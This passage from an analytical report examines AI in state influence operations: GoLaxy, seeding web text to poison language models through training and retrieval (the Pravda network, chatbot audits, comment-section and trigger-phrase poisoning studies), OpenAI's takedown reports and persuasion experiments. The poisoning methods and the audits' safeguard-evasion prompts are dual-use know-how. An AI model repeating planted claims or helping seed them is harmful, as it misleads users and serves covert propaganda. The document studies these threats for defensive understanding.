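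In their speeches, the developers say that accounts are expensive and ask for help, which counts against Benson's claim. Ohlberg, drawing on Doublethink Lab's analysis, reports that the fake accounts in the files were at an early stage and didn't yet seem to be part of sophisticated campaigns. Fully autonomous systems were mostly still in testing. James Mulvenon, who studies Chinese information operations and considers GoLaxy "incredibly important", told The New York Times that such operations "are harder than they sound".

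The archive better supports the cautious reading. GoLaxy had collected a great deal of data, built profiles from it, and had customers in the security services. There is much less evidence that it had working accounts, and none that those accounts changed anyone's opinion.

But the archive is also old. A 2026 language model could hold the conversations that the developers promised in 2020, so the content stage would now be fairly easy. Fake accounts may also have become easier to keep running undetected. In the podcast discussion *The GoLaxy Revelations*, Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues (2025) noted that platforms have cut back the teams that look for such accounts and that cooperation between platforms, researchers and government has broken down. The Trump administration has also dismantled the federal teams that warned the public about foreign campaigns. If detection was GoLaxy's main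 obstacle, these American decisions may have helped it more than DeepSeek did.

Even a simple network can do harm without persuading anybody. Ohlberg describes how coordinated accounts can mass-report a critic's posts, or flood a discussion at a sensitive moment so that nobody can follow it. Neither tactic requires a convincing persona or good English, and the industry has years of practice at both in China.

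## Seeding text for language models to repeat

GoLaxy's developers found it hard to maintain convincing fake accounts on foreign platforms. Seeding text for language models, often called LLM grooming, requires no accounts. A propagandist publishes a claim on web pages for a model to learn from or look up, and the model may then repeat it to people who have never heard of the website.

Seeded text can reach a language model either during training or through retrieval, when a chatbot finds the text in a live web search while answering a question.

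### From a planted page to an answer

Suppose a campaign wants chatbots to repeat the claim that a NATO exercise killed the fish in a small Finnish bay. Planting a web page could achieve this within days through retrieval, but only if somebody asks about the fish, the chatbot searches the web, the search engine ranks the page near the top, and the model relies on it. The developer may have blocked the website, or the model may identify it as propaganda. The claim will probably also fail if a Finnish newspaper has already explained the dead fish. But if nobody else has written about them, the planted page may be all the chatbot finds. Researchers call this lack of other sources a data void.

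Planting a claim through training takes longer, and the claim has to pass more filters. First, a crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk, has to fetch the page. Software then strips out menus and adverts, and developers discard duplicates and text that looks badly written. The model has to learn the claim despite everything else in its data about the bay, and keep it through the later training that turns it into an assistant. A claim that gets this far is hard to remove, because blocking the website no longer helps and the answer may not show where the claim came from.

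A site's design can accidentally keep its text out of training data. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, examined Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive contained pages from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese PR firms that spread state media under other names, but the pages DFRLab checked had no article text because the sites load it with JavaScript, which the archive's crawler doesn't run.

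A campaign can also plant text on other people's websites. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues simulated this with reader comments in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). They found comments on 3.4 per cent of about 182,000 web pages. When they replaced the real comments with their own text, 72 per cent of it survived extraction, and 5.5 per cent of that passed the filters used for one open training dataset. Overall, about one page in 750 would carry the planted text into the training data. To place 250 documents, a campaign would have to try roughly 190,000 pages but post only about 6,300 comments, because most of the pages have no comments section. The estimate assumes that no website blocks the comments.

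### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected case of seeding is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that repost content from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. The sites target 49 countries in dozens of languages, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the wider network in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

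Estimates of its output vary. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, counted about 20,000 articles every 48 hours, or 3.6 million a year, and thought the true figure was higher. According to Pulse-Z, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted about 6,000 a day in 2024, or about 2.2 million a year, and as many as 23,000 a day in May 2025.

Hardly anyone reads the network's sites. One of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, compared with about 14.4 million for RT's. The network's Telegram channels averaged 43 followers.

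The American Sunlight Project was the first to argue that the network was aimed at language models. In a February 2025 report, it reasoned that so much text with so few readers was probably meant for another audience. The sites are also easy to copy because, as DFRLab points out, they give crawlers a full directory of their pages.

This evidence is reasonable but indirect. Ordinary publishers provide such directories too, and a network with few readers may have failed to attract more. A contractor paid by volume would also have reason to publish millions of articles that nobody reads.

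Some people in Moscow had certainly thought of influencing language models. In January 2025 John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda there, told a round table that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". But Dougan has his own fake news sites, and the remarks NewsGuard quotes don't mention the Pravda network.

DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Wikipedia contributors citing Pravda sites as sources. Claims planted on those sites could reach chatbots through Wikipedia, because developers train models on it and chatbots look things up there. A filter that blocks every Pravda address would still let through Wikipedia articles that repeat the claims.

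### Why the audits disagree

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, drew wide attention to the network in March 2025 by reporting that chatbots repeated the network's false claims a third of the time. Seven weeks later, researchers in Manchester and Bern ran their own test and found a rate of 5 per cent. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, reported this result and concluded that there was little evidence of grooming. A newer audit, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), used NewsGuard's database of false claims but left out the most hostile kind of prompt.

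| | NewsGuard, March 2025 | Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | NPR, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4, each tested from two cities | 6 |
| Subject | 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network | 13 questions about Kremlin-linked claims | 15 false claims spread by Russia, China or Iran |
| Prompts | One-third neutral, one-third leading, one-third malicious | Neutral, asking for yes or no | Half neutral, half leading |
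| Answers | 450 | 416 | 180 |
| Result | 34 per cent repeated the claim, 48 per cent debunked it, 18 per cent did neither | 5 per cent supported the claim | About three-quarters debunked the claim |

The choice of prompts explains much of the difference. In 150 of the 450 prompts, NewsGuard's testers posed as a "malign actor" who wanted the chatbot to produce misinformation, sometimes adding instructions for getting round its safeguards. The chatbots repeated a falsehood in 151 answers overall, but NewsGuard didn't publish separate figures for each style of prompt. If 100 of those answers came from malicious prompts, for example, the rate for the other 300 prompts would be 17 per cent. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a note of caution.

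Leading questions can also affect chatbots' answers. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of the ten chatbots explained a ban that never happened. Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, was never available in Ukraine. Alyukov and colleagues instead asked whether Zelensky had banned Truth Social, which invites the model to check.

But wording doesn't explain everything. NewsGuard and Alyukov's team both asked the neutral question of whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, and four of the ten chatbots NewsGuard tested said yes. NewsGuard tested chatbots from six more companies than Alyukov's team did. By April, NewsGuard's debunking was also online, where a chatbot could find it.

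Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids for the Pravda citations because these appeared only in answers to narrow questions that few reliable outlets had covered, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Broad questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, produced none. The network's sites appeared in 34 of the 416 answers, 28 of them from Microsoft's Copilot, and only four of the 34 used the links to support a false claim. Google's Gemini supported false claims most often, in 13.5 per cent of its answers, but never cited Pravda.

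This explains the citations well, but it doesn't rule out grooming. A network that posts thousands of articles a day will fill many gaps without aiming at any. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a campaign to exploit gaps would concentrate on obscure subjects, while Pravda copies almost everything. That argument concerns intent, and a user who gets a false answer is no better off if nobody planned it. The sample was also small, since the 416 answers came from 13 questions asked 32 times each.

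Models sometimes cite sources that they can identify as unreliable. In a 2025 test described in Gary Marcus's newsletter, OpenAI's o3 cited articles from the Pravda network in response to two of seven prompts, although it could also describe the network as unreliable.

The 2026 results are more reassuring, at least for chatbots. NPR counted muddled answers as failures, so the quarter of answers that failed includes some that were partly right. Unlike the earlier audits, NPR's also compared chatbots with ordinary web search. Falsehoods went unchallenged less often in chatbot answers than on the first page of search results. The AI summaries that search engines put above their results did worse than both, and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of the claims. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28 per cent of the time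 in January, but those claims were about the news in general.

NPR also cites work by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, who found that AI tools make more errors when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. This supports the data void explanation and suggests that a seeding campaign would work best with small local stories, such as the one about the dead fish in the Finnish bay.

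All these audits start from a falsehood the testers already know is circulating. They measure how a chatbot handles it, but not how often ordinary people ask about it. Google complained to NPR that such queries are rare. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but it also has the search records, which outsiders would need to check the claim.

### How much text changes a trained model

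Researchers can learn little about training from audits of chatbots that can search the web. To study training, they have to plant text in the data and train a model on it.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted documents in the training data of models with up to 13 billion parameters. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 made every model produce gibberish whenever a particular trigger phrase appeared, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

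DFRLab overstates this study's result when it cites it as showing that 250 documents can compromise a large model's answers. Nothing else in the training data indicates what should follow a made-up trigger phrase, whereas a model trained on the false claim that the United States runs bioweapons laboratories in Ukraine is also trained on everything else people have written about the subject.

Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included short planted texts favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When the planted text made up 0.1 per cent of the data, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5 per cent of test cases, compared with 52.5 per cent for a clean model. After standard instruction training, the gap shrank from 19 percentage points to less than three. Larger models generally kept less of the effect than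 smaller ones, which is encouraging, but all of these models were tiny by commercial standards.

Pravda's presence in training data is small but growing. DFRLab found 37 pages from Pravda's English-language site in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Each release of the archive holds roughly two billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in a single release, they would make up about 0.002 per cent of it. They also cover thousands of different stories, while Graf's planted texts all promoted the same preference.

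DFRLab predicts that the pages will almost certainly skew future models, but it couldn't test this because the model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on text that predates most of them. When given the first sentence of a 2023 RT article about the supposed laboratories, the model continued it almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the model reproduced nothing from a website of Doppelgänger, another Russian influence campaign, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. A model that can complete the RT text may also still label its claims false when a user asks about them.

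The evidence that openly published state media changes models is much stronger. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found text matching Chinese state-scripted or state-curated articles in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese part of an open training dataset. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24 per cent. Most of the copies were on sites that weren't known government or news domains, so a filter that blocked those domains would miss them.

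The researchers then trained Llama 2 further on 6,400 state-scripted articles. When asked about China's government in Chinese, the retrained model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80 per cent of the time. Training on other Chinese text also made the answers more favourable, but by less. Commercial models also answer more favourably in Chinese than in English. Messing, one of the researchers, repeated that test on current models and found the same pattern.

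Waight and colleagues think this influence has so far been unintentional. If so, what Beijing wrote for its own citizens has changed models more than Pravda's millions of little-read articles are known to have done.

Reliable publishers may be making the problem worse by blocking crawlers. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that outlets under government editorial control supplied 39 per cent of the state-media pages in English web crawls in 2013 and 93 per cent in 2025. The recent jump came mainly from independent public broadcasters blocking crawlers. The 93 per cent includes Voice of America, which the paper's media database reclassified as controlled in 2025. State media of every kind still makes up only 0.19 per cent of English pages, but its share is 17.8 per cent in Uyghur and 7.8 per cent in Belarusian, which have much less other text. In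 the paper's retrieval tests, giving a model a country's state media moved its answers on territorial disputes towards that country's claims, and English-language outlets aimed at foreigners had the strongest effect.

### Whose data counts as polluted

PLA authors have raised the danger only in general terms. Takagi, for example, found warnings about contaminated training data in PLA Daily. *Decoding China's AI-Powered 'Algorithmic Cognitive Warfare'* (2024), by the US think tank SCSP, found Chinese military thinkers describing language models as a possible future attack surface.

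China's civilian authorities are more specific. *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says* (Zou, 2025) reports that the Ministry of State Security warned about polluted training data in August 2025. In April 2026 the ministry described an underground industry that floods the web with fake reviews and product comparisons so that chatbots will recommend its clients. It said that the text reaches models through both training and retrieval, and that foreign forces could easily exploit the business. China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026) shows that this commercial problem is merging with older political fears. In March the senior political adviser Miao Wei listed "value infiltration" and "cognitive manipulation" among AI's risks in the Party's main newspaper.

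Russian officials complain that Western models are already biased. In 2023 Putin said that Western search engines and generative models often ignore Russian culture. The new Russian law favours domestic models that pass a values test. Dougan told his Moscow audience that Western sources had biased existing models and that "we need to train it from the Russian perspective". On that view, flooding the web with Russian articles corrects the data.

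European writers treat the same articles as the contamination. InfoRadar (2025), a Romanian defence ministry website, warned that the Pravda network's low readership was not reassuring because its real targets were search engines and language models. Krewson's idea that machine cognition is a target of cognitive warfare covers this case, but a headquarters can't use it to decide which sources to block.

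*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers responded to this concern by filtering Russian-language data by source and subject. They argue that Russian law suppresses opposing views on some topics, so the surviving text makes the official position look like a consensus. Such filtering can remove honest Russian writing along with the propaganda.

The country a language model is adapted for is a poor guide to how well it resists disinformation. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) tested open-weight models adapted for Ukrainian and Russian users. When the questions were in Russian, the Ukrainian-oriented model was the least resistant to Russian disinformation, and the Russian-oriented model gave the firmest rejections of it. A Ukrainian ministry that chose the local model for safety could therefore expose its Russian-speaking users to more disinformation.

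Jennifer Swanson, the US Army's head of software acquisition, said any commercial language model that learns from the internet "is poisoned today", according to Breaking Defense's *'Poisoned' data could wreck AIs in wartime, warns Army software acquisition chief*. She was more concerned about the algorithms that will inform battlefield decisions, and didn't think the Army's own data was poisoned yet.

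An opinion column in TheBlaze, a conservative outlet, calls for the United States to adopt an offensive doctrine that includes polluting Chinese language models. The column has no official standing. Its proposal could also pollute American models, because American crawlers can copy any text planted on the open web for Chinese crawlers to find.

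## What AI has changed in known operations

Chinese and American texts describe AI that would profile an audience, write to each person in it and learn from the replies with little human help. In the operations that companies and researchers have exposed since 2023, AI does a lot of the writing and paperwork, and people still do most of the other work.

Much of this evidence comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. It bans accounts that it links to covert operations and publishes reports on what their users asked for. It rates many of the operations on the Breakout Scale, which measures only reach and runs from one (activity that stays on a single platform) to six.

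### A Chinese police user and a contractor

In mid-October 2025 a ChatGPT user asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia and soon became prime minister. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) links the user to Chinese law enforcement. The plan called for fake accounts to spread hostile comments about her, emails to politicians from invented foreign residents, and posts stirring up anger about living costs and US tariffs.

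ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user came back with a status report to polish, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI traced one of the campaign's hashtags, meaning "right-wing symbiont", to posts on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv. Hardly anyone saw them; the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views, and no video on a related YouTube channel had more than four. The user said that platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days. One Pixiv account labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, so the operators had probably used another model to draw them.

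The user also asked ChatGPT to edit reports on a much larger effort called "cyber special operations". One report claimed that 300 operators worked in the user's province, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The provincial teams had reportedly experimented on their own computers with two Chinese language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI couldn't confirm the claim.

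Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations of such cases, called the effort "industrialized", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says*. But few of its posts drew much engagement. In one update, the user recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or under 0.3 per cent, received more than 300 shares or comments. Some of those shares may have come from the unit's own accounts. If a language model doubled the output and nothing else changed, at most another 150 posts would reach that level of engagement.

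Harassment may have worked better. The reports describe operators who provoked dissidents into arguments and then filed thousands of complaints about the dissidents' replies, posed as US immigration officials to frighten a critic, and spread a fake obituary of the activist Jie Lijian. OpenAI found that X had restricted the account of one target, Hui Bo, but couldn't establish why. AI played a small part, with some of the complaints to platforms apparently including AI-generated screenshots as evidence.

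OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a second Chinese case. Operators who probably worked for a private technology company with provincial government clients asked ChatGPT for comments and comic strips blaming data centres for Americans' electricity bills. They based some of this material on a regional newspaper's report about a power auction. Fake accounts then posted the material on X beside links to real news. The operators also asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms.

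OpenAI found "no evidence of meaningful breakout" from the data centre campaign. It didn't rate that campaign separately, but put another Chinese one, about tariffs and technology, in Category One, the lowest. OpenAI needs data centres, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to foreign opponents of them. It does acknowledge that the campaign drew on existing local concerns. For example, a Chinese company copied an Ohio family's sincere complaint about its bill.

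Neither case shows what the PLA is doing. One involves the police and the other a contractor for provincial officials. Both often focus mainly on critics of the Party, whereas the PLA's cognitive domain operations are meant to weaken an enemy's will to fight. Even Spamouflage, which The Washington Times linked to the PLA, seems to be a police operation. Meta attributed it to people associated with Chinese law enforcement in 2023, and a website mentioned in the ChatGPT user's reports matched one that OpenAI had already tied to Spamouflage. Western analysts who cite such campaigns as proof that the PLA has put its theories into practice are treating two different institutions as one.

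### A Russian website before and after AI

The best measurement of what a propagandist gains from a language model comes from DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet but was part of a Russian operation. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analysed 22,889 articles the site published between April and November 2023. Until September, the site copied stories almost word for word from outlets such as RT and The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site. Then it began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite stories, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media.

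The researchers could date the change to 20 September because the operators carelessly published some articles with the model's notes still attached, including a note that the text favoured Republicans and portrayed Democrats negatively. Other notes showed that a model had scored stories for importance, presumably to help choose which ones to rewrite.

Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The site had slowed in the two months before the change, so Wack and colleagues used its busier period as the baseline, which makes the estimate more conservative. They can't rule out that the operation also changed in other ways, such as adding staff.

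They also report a wider range of topics. They used a statistical model to estimate each article's mix of 28 topics, then calculated the entropy of that mix, which is zero when an article covers one topic and rises as it mixes more. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This measures variety within articles, so a site that ran separate articles on football, tax and Ukraine would still score zero. Better evidence of a change in coverage comes from the wider choice of sources and from a separate classifier, which found more about guns, crime and international news after the switch. The increase in coverage of guns and crime remained after the researchers allowed for the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

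An experiment with 880 American adults tested the persuasiveness of ten articles about Ukraine from before the change and ten from after it. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with an article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. The site had copied most of the older articles from human journalists and commentators, so a language model from 2023 was already about as persuasive as the writers it replaced.

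DC Weekly helped spread more than a dozen carefully invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. One claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, as did members of the US Congress. The site's most damaging stories didn't depend on the extra output of rewritten news, which Wack and colleagues think served mainly to make the site look like a real newspaper.

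### Storm-1516 and Rybar

The Russian network known as Storm-1516 or CopyCop uses a similar method on a larger scale. It started in late 2023 with videos of real people posing as whistleblowers and had moved to AI-generated personas and deepfakes by early 2024, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s biggest disinformation machine isn’t RT* (2025). It plants its stories on AI-assisted news sites with names like BostonTimes.org. Recorded Future counted about 300 new sites in 2025, 94 of them aimed at Germany, as summarised in Apostol's *CopyCop Expands Russian Disinformation Campaigns with 300 New Fake Websites in 2025* (2025).

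NewsGuard found 24 false claims by Storm-1516 in 2025, compared with 15 by the state outlets RT and Sputnik combined. Five claims from November appeared in 11,900 articles and posts with 43 million views. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that identified more than 190 fabricated stories, one of which US Vice President JD Vance repeated. Microsoft recorded more than 1,000 AI-generated videos made for the network in the first three months of 2026, according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks*.

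These counts use different methods and periods, but 1,000 videos in a quarter is far more than 24 false claims in a year. AI seems to have increased the number of versions and websites more than the number of stories. It's unclear how much of the reach comes from AI, since Storm-1516 also uses anonymous bloggers with many thousands of followers to distribute its material.

An operator at Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most viewed tweet had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. This is close to a natural experiment on how an account's following affects reach, because the same model wrote all the tweets at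 once for the same purpose. The tweets weren't identical, though, so wording may have made some difference.

The Rybar operator also used ChatGPT to translate and edit proposals for covert campaigns in Africa. The most ambitious would have cost up to $600,000 a year and included local agents and large events. OpenAI found no sign that any of this happened on the ground. The same operator promoted REST Media, an outlet that researchers have linked to Rybar and that closed in March 2026. According to gnidaproject's *Disinformation update*, most of its articles had fewer than 1,000 views.

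### Real outlets spread more than fake accounts

In October 2026 OpenAI gave an operation a Category Five rating for the first time. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the operation "Dark Clark". Russians ran a fake think tank in Latin America, the Social Research Center, through an invented woman named Mia Clark. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre's local employees seem to have believed they were doing honest research, and that much of what it published was their own work.

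The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They also used it to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. In one case, they claimed to have posed as the local education authority in Lima and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom many Poles revile. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. But the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

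In the same month's Iranian case, the operators used ChatGPT to improve long articles, write pitches to editors under seven false names, and generate batches of social media comments. About a dozen outlets ran nearly 100 of the articles. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four but the comments only Category Two.

| Operation | Origin | Main use of ChatGPT | Breakout rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Clark | Russia | Internal reports, some forgeries | 5 |
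| Bogus Bylines, articles | Iran | Editing articles and pitching them to editors | 4 |
| No Bell | Russia | Articles and posts about African politics | Low 4 |
| Fish Food | Rybar network | Posts, comments and translation | High 3 |
| International Burke Institute | Russia | Posts promoting a fake institute | Low 3 |
| Bogus Bylines, comments | Iran | Batches of short comments | 2 |
| Tech and Tariffs | China | Short comments and cartoons | 1 |

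The operation at the top of the table relied least on ChatGPT for its content, while the one at the bottom used it mainly for content. A fake author can still get generated text into a real outlet. In No Bell, African news sites published articles by "Dr Manuel Godsin", a scholar who appears not to exist. On one site, someone had deleted the dashes typical of AI writing, leaving garbled sentences.

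The institute in the table was an elaborate fake that used little AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) found that the operators had copied 34 of the 36 articles it checked on the institute's website, sometimes crediting the wrong author. One study of migration, for example, was credited to an Australian professor of food science.

Among 30 operations that OpenAI has exposed, those that got material into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. This partly reflects how the scale is defined, since any operation that appears in mainstream media qualifies for Category Four. The Rybar tweets support the same conclusion without depending on the scale.

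### Taiwan's counts and Western operations

Taiwan's National Security Bureau, which counts Chinese activity against the island, reported about 2.16 million pieces of "controversial information" in 2024, up from 1.33 million in 2023, and more than 28,000 suspicious accounts. Takagi notes that Taiwanese officials reported another sharp rise in 2025. These figures depend on what officials consider controversial and how hard they look for it. They also don't show how much of the material came from a language model. The totals could include many copies of the same post, which can be made without AI.

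The European Union's diplomatic service recorded 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025 and found AI-generated or AI-manipulated material in 27 per cent of them, about 146, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia scales up disinformation operations with AI, new report shows*. The service attributed 29 per cent of incidents to Russia and 6 per cent to China, and left 65 per cent unattributed. The true share involving AI is probably higher, because investigators can easily miss generated text that has been edited well.

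Western militaries run covert campaigns too. In 2022 Meta removed a network of fake accounts that it linked to people associated with the US military. Researchers at Stanford and the analysis company Graphika found that some of the network's profile pictures were faces made with an early form of generative AI. In 2024 Reuters reported that the Pentagon had secretly used fake accounts in the Philippines to discredit China's Covid vaccine. Both campaigns began before ChatGPT, and neither is known to have used a language model to write its posts.

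The clearest case from a US partner is a commercial operation by the Israeli company Stoic. It used OpenAI's models to write and edit articles and comments and to invent biographies for fake accounts, according to KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*. Some of its activity targeted India's elections. OpenAI's recent reports include no American military operations, but this is weak evidence that none use AI. A US unit could use a model under a government contract or run one on its own network, and an American company that found a US operation might not disclose it.

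### The before-and-after study

In *Amplification to Synthesis*, Cho and Yoon (2026) try to detect the effect of generative AI by comparing posts from the 2016 and 2024 US presidential elections. The 2016 set contains 1,063 posts by accounts that Twitter attributed to Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company that ran fake American accounts. The 2024 set contains 132,923 posts about the election. Each set covers about seven hours on the day of a presidential debate.

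Cho and Yoon found that retweets fell from 40 per cent of posts to 0.01 per cent, while original posts rose from 59 to 93 per cent. They then grouped posts with similar meanings and compared their wording using the Jaccard score, which is the number of words two posts share divided by the number of distinct words across the two posts. For example, "NATO killed the fish" and "NATO exercise killed our fish" share three of six distinct words, which gives a score of 0.5. The average score within groups fell from 0.99 in 2016 to 0.27 in 2024. A language model could produce many posts on one subject in different words, and Cho and Yoon call the pattern consistent with generative AI.

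Ordinary people also produce it. The study's 2024 posts appear to come from a collection described in *A Public Dataset Tracking Social Media Discourse* (Balasubramanian, Zou and colleagues, 2024), which gathered public posts containing election keywords such as "Biden" or "MAGA". In one group of 1,372 posts, people and news outlets were reporting that Taylor Swift had endorsed Kamala Harris. The 2024 posts don't come from an identified influence operation, so the study compares Russian trolls with people and news outlets posting about the election.

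The retweets may also have vanished because of how the data was collected. Balasubramanian and colleagues write that their software needed a separate filter to collect retweets when an ordinary search didn't find them. The near-perfect Jaccard score for 2016 mostly reflects retweets, which repeat the original by definition.

The results on timing are more mixed. In 2016, 91 per cent of the posts appeared in the same second as at least one other, compared with 8 per cent in a random sample of 1,063 posts from 2024. But the sample included fewer than one post in a hundred, which removes most of these matches. If 1,063 posts fell at random across seven hours, about 4 per cent would share a second, and bursts of posting during a debate would raise that figure.

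Cho and Yoon found one suspicious group of 616 posts from 2024, of which 26 on the same subject appeared in a single second. The timing looks automated, but software could schedule posts long before language models existed. They compare this group with one of only 15 posts from 2016, so the comparison doesn't establish a trend.

The study includes no observations of anyone using AI, and it states that it doesn't confirm that AI caused the differences. Its results also don't show that influence operations changed, which would require posts from an identified operation in 2024.

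### Which stage has changed most

AI has clearly changed content production more than the other four stages of an influence operation. DC Weekly more than doubled its output without a measurable loss of persuasiveness, Storm-1516 makes hundreds of videos, and AI lets a Russian speaker write posts in English, Spanish and German. This part of what military writers promised has happened.

AI has probably changed data collection and profiling too, but the evidence is thinner, mainly the Chinese police user's unconfirmed claims and plans such as GoLaxy's. None of these operations is known to have used personal profiles to write a different message for each target, the kind of tailoring described in Green's definition of cognitive warfare.

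Distribution has changed less. AI now writes pitches to editors and code for managing accounts, which saves time, but an operation still needs a popular account, a willing outlet or an unsuspecting employee to reach many people. Nimmo made the same point in 2024.

AI may even have made assessments of these campaigns less accurate. In several cases, operators used ChatGPT to polish reports for their superiors, and some of those reports were exaggerated. A well-written progress report makes it harder for superiors to notice that a campaign is failing.

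Criminals have come closest to the autonomous persona on SOCOM's wish list. OpenAI describes a dating scam, probably based in Cambodia, in which paid advertisements sent Indonesian men to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot directed them to Telegram, where people using ChatGPT took over and demanded money. The scammers seem to have handled hundreds of targets at a time. Unlike propagandists, they could measure their success by the money they received.

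### What investigators can't see

Operations become public only when someone catches them, so clumsy ones are overrepresented among known cases. The DC Weekly study was possible because operators left a model's notes in their articles. A more careful site might have used AI just as heavily without anyone noticing. Success can also attract attention, and Storm-1516 became well known partly because its stories spread. But campaigns that persuade people quietly are the least likely to appear in these reports.

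A model's developer also sees only part of an operation. In 2025 OpenAI learned from an Anthropic report that an actor OpenAI had already caught was running another campaign with Anthropic's model, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Operators who run open-weight models on their own computers don't appear in either company's records. OpenAI knew about the provincial teams' use of DeepSeek only because someone asked ChatGPT to improve a report that mentioned it.

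ChatGPT's records may give a distorted picture of how operations use AI. If the Chinese police write posts with a local model and use ChatGPT only to tidy up reports, OpenAI will see mostly reports. The same could be true of Dark Clark, where OpenAI saw little generated content. The low reach of many campaigns is less likely to result from this limited view, because investigators measured it on the platforms and not in ChatGPT's records. However, platforms had deleted some accounts before anyone could count their views.

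OpenAI also has a reputation to protect. Its *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) is subtitled "no significant audience increase due to our services". Outsiders can check the view counts, but they can't read the banned users' conversations or find out how many similar accounts the company missed.

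## What experiments say about AI persuasion

Investigators who expose an influence operation can count its posts and views but seldom learn whether it changed anyone's mind. Researchers can measure this in experiments by randomly assigning some participants to talk to a persuasive chatbot, then comparing their opinions with those of the other participants. The results bear on an assumption behind much of the military writing on generative AI, from PLA Daily's theory pages to SOCOM's wish list, that cheap, tailored text will change many people's minds.

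### Three studies from 2025

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), recruited 76,977 British adults to discuss politics with language models. It tested 19 models on 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a model tried to change their rating in a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Conversations with GPT-4o moved ratings about nine points relative to a control group, while a 200-word message by the same model moved them 6.1 points. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the conversations' effect remained.

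An average shift of nine points could come from everyone becoming slightly less sure or from a few people reversing their views completely, so it doesn't show how many people changed sides.

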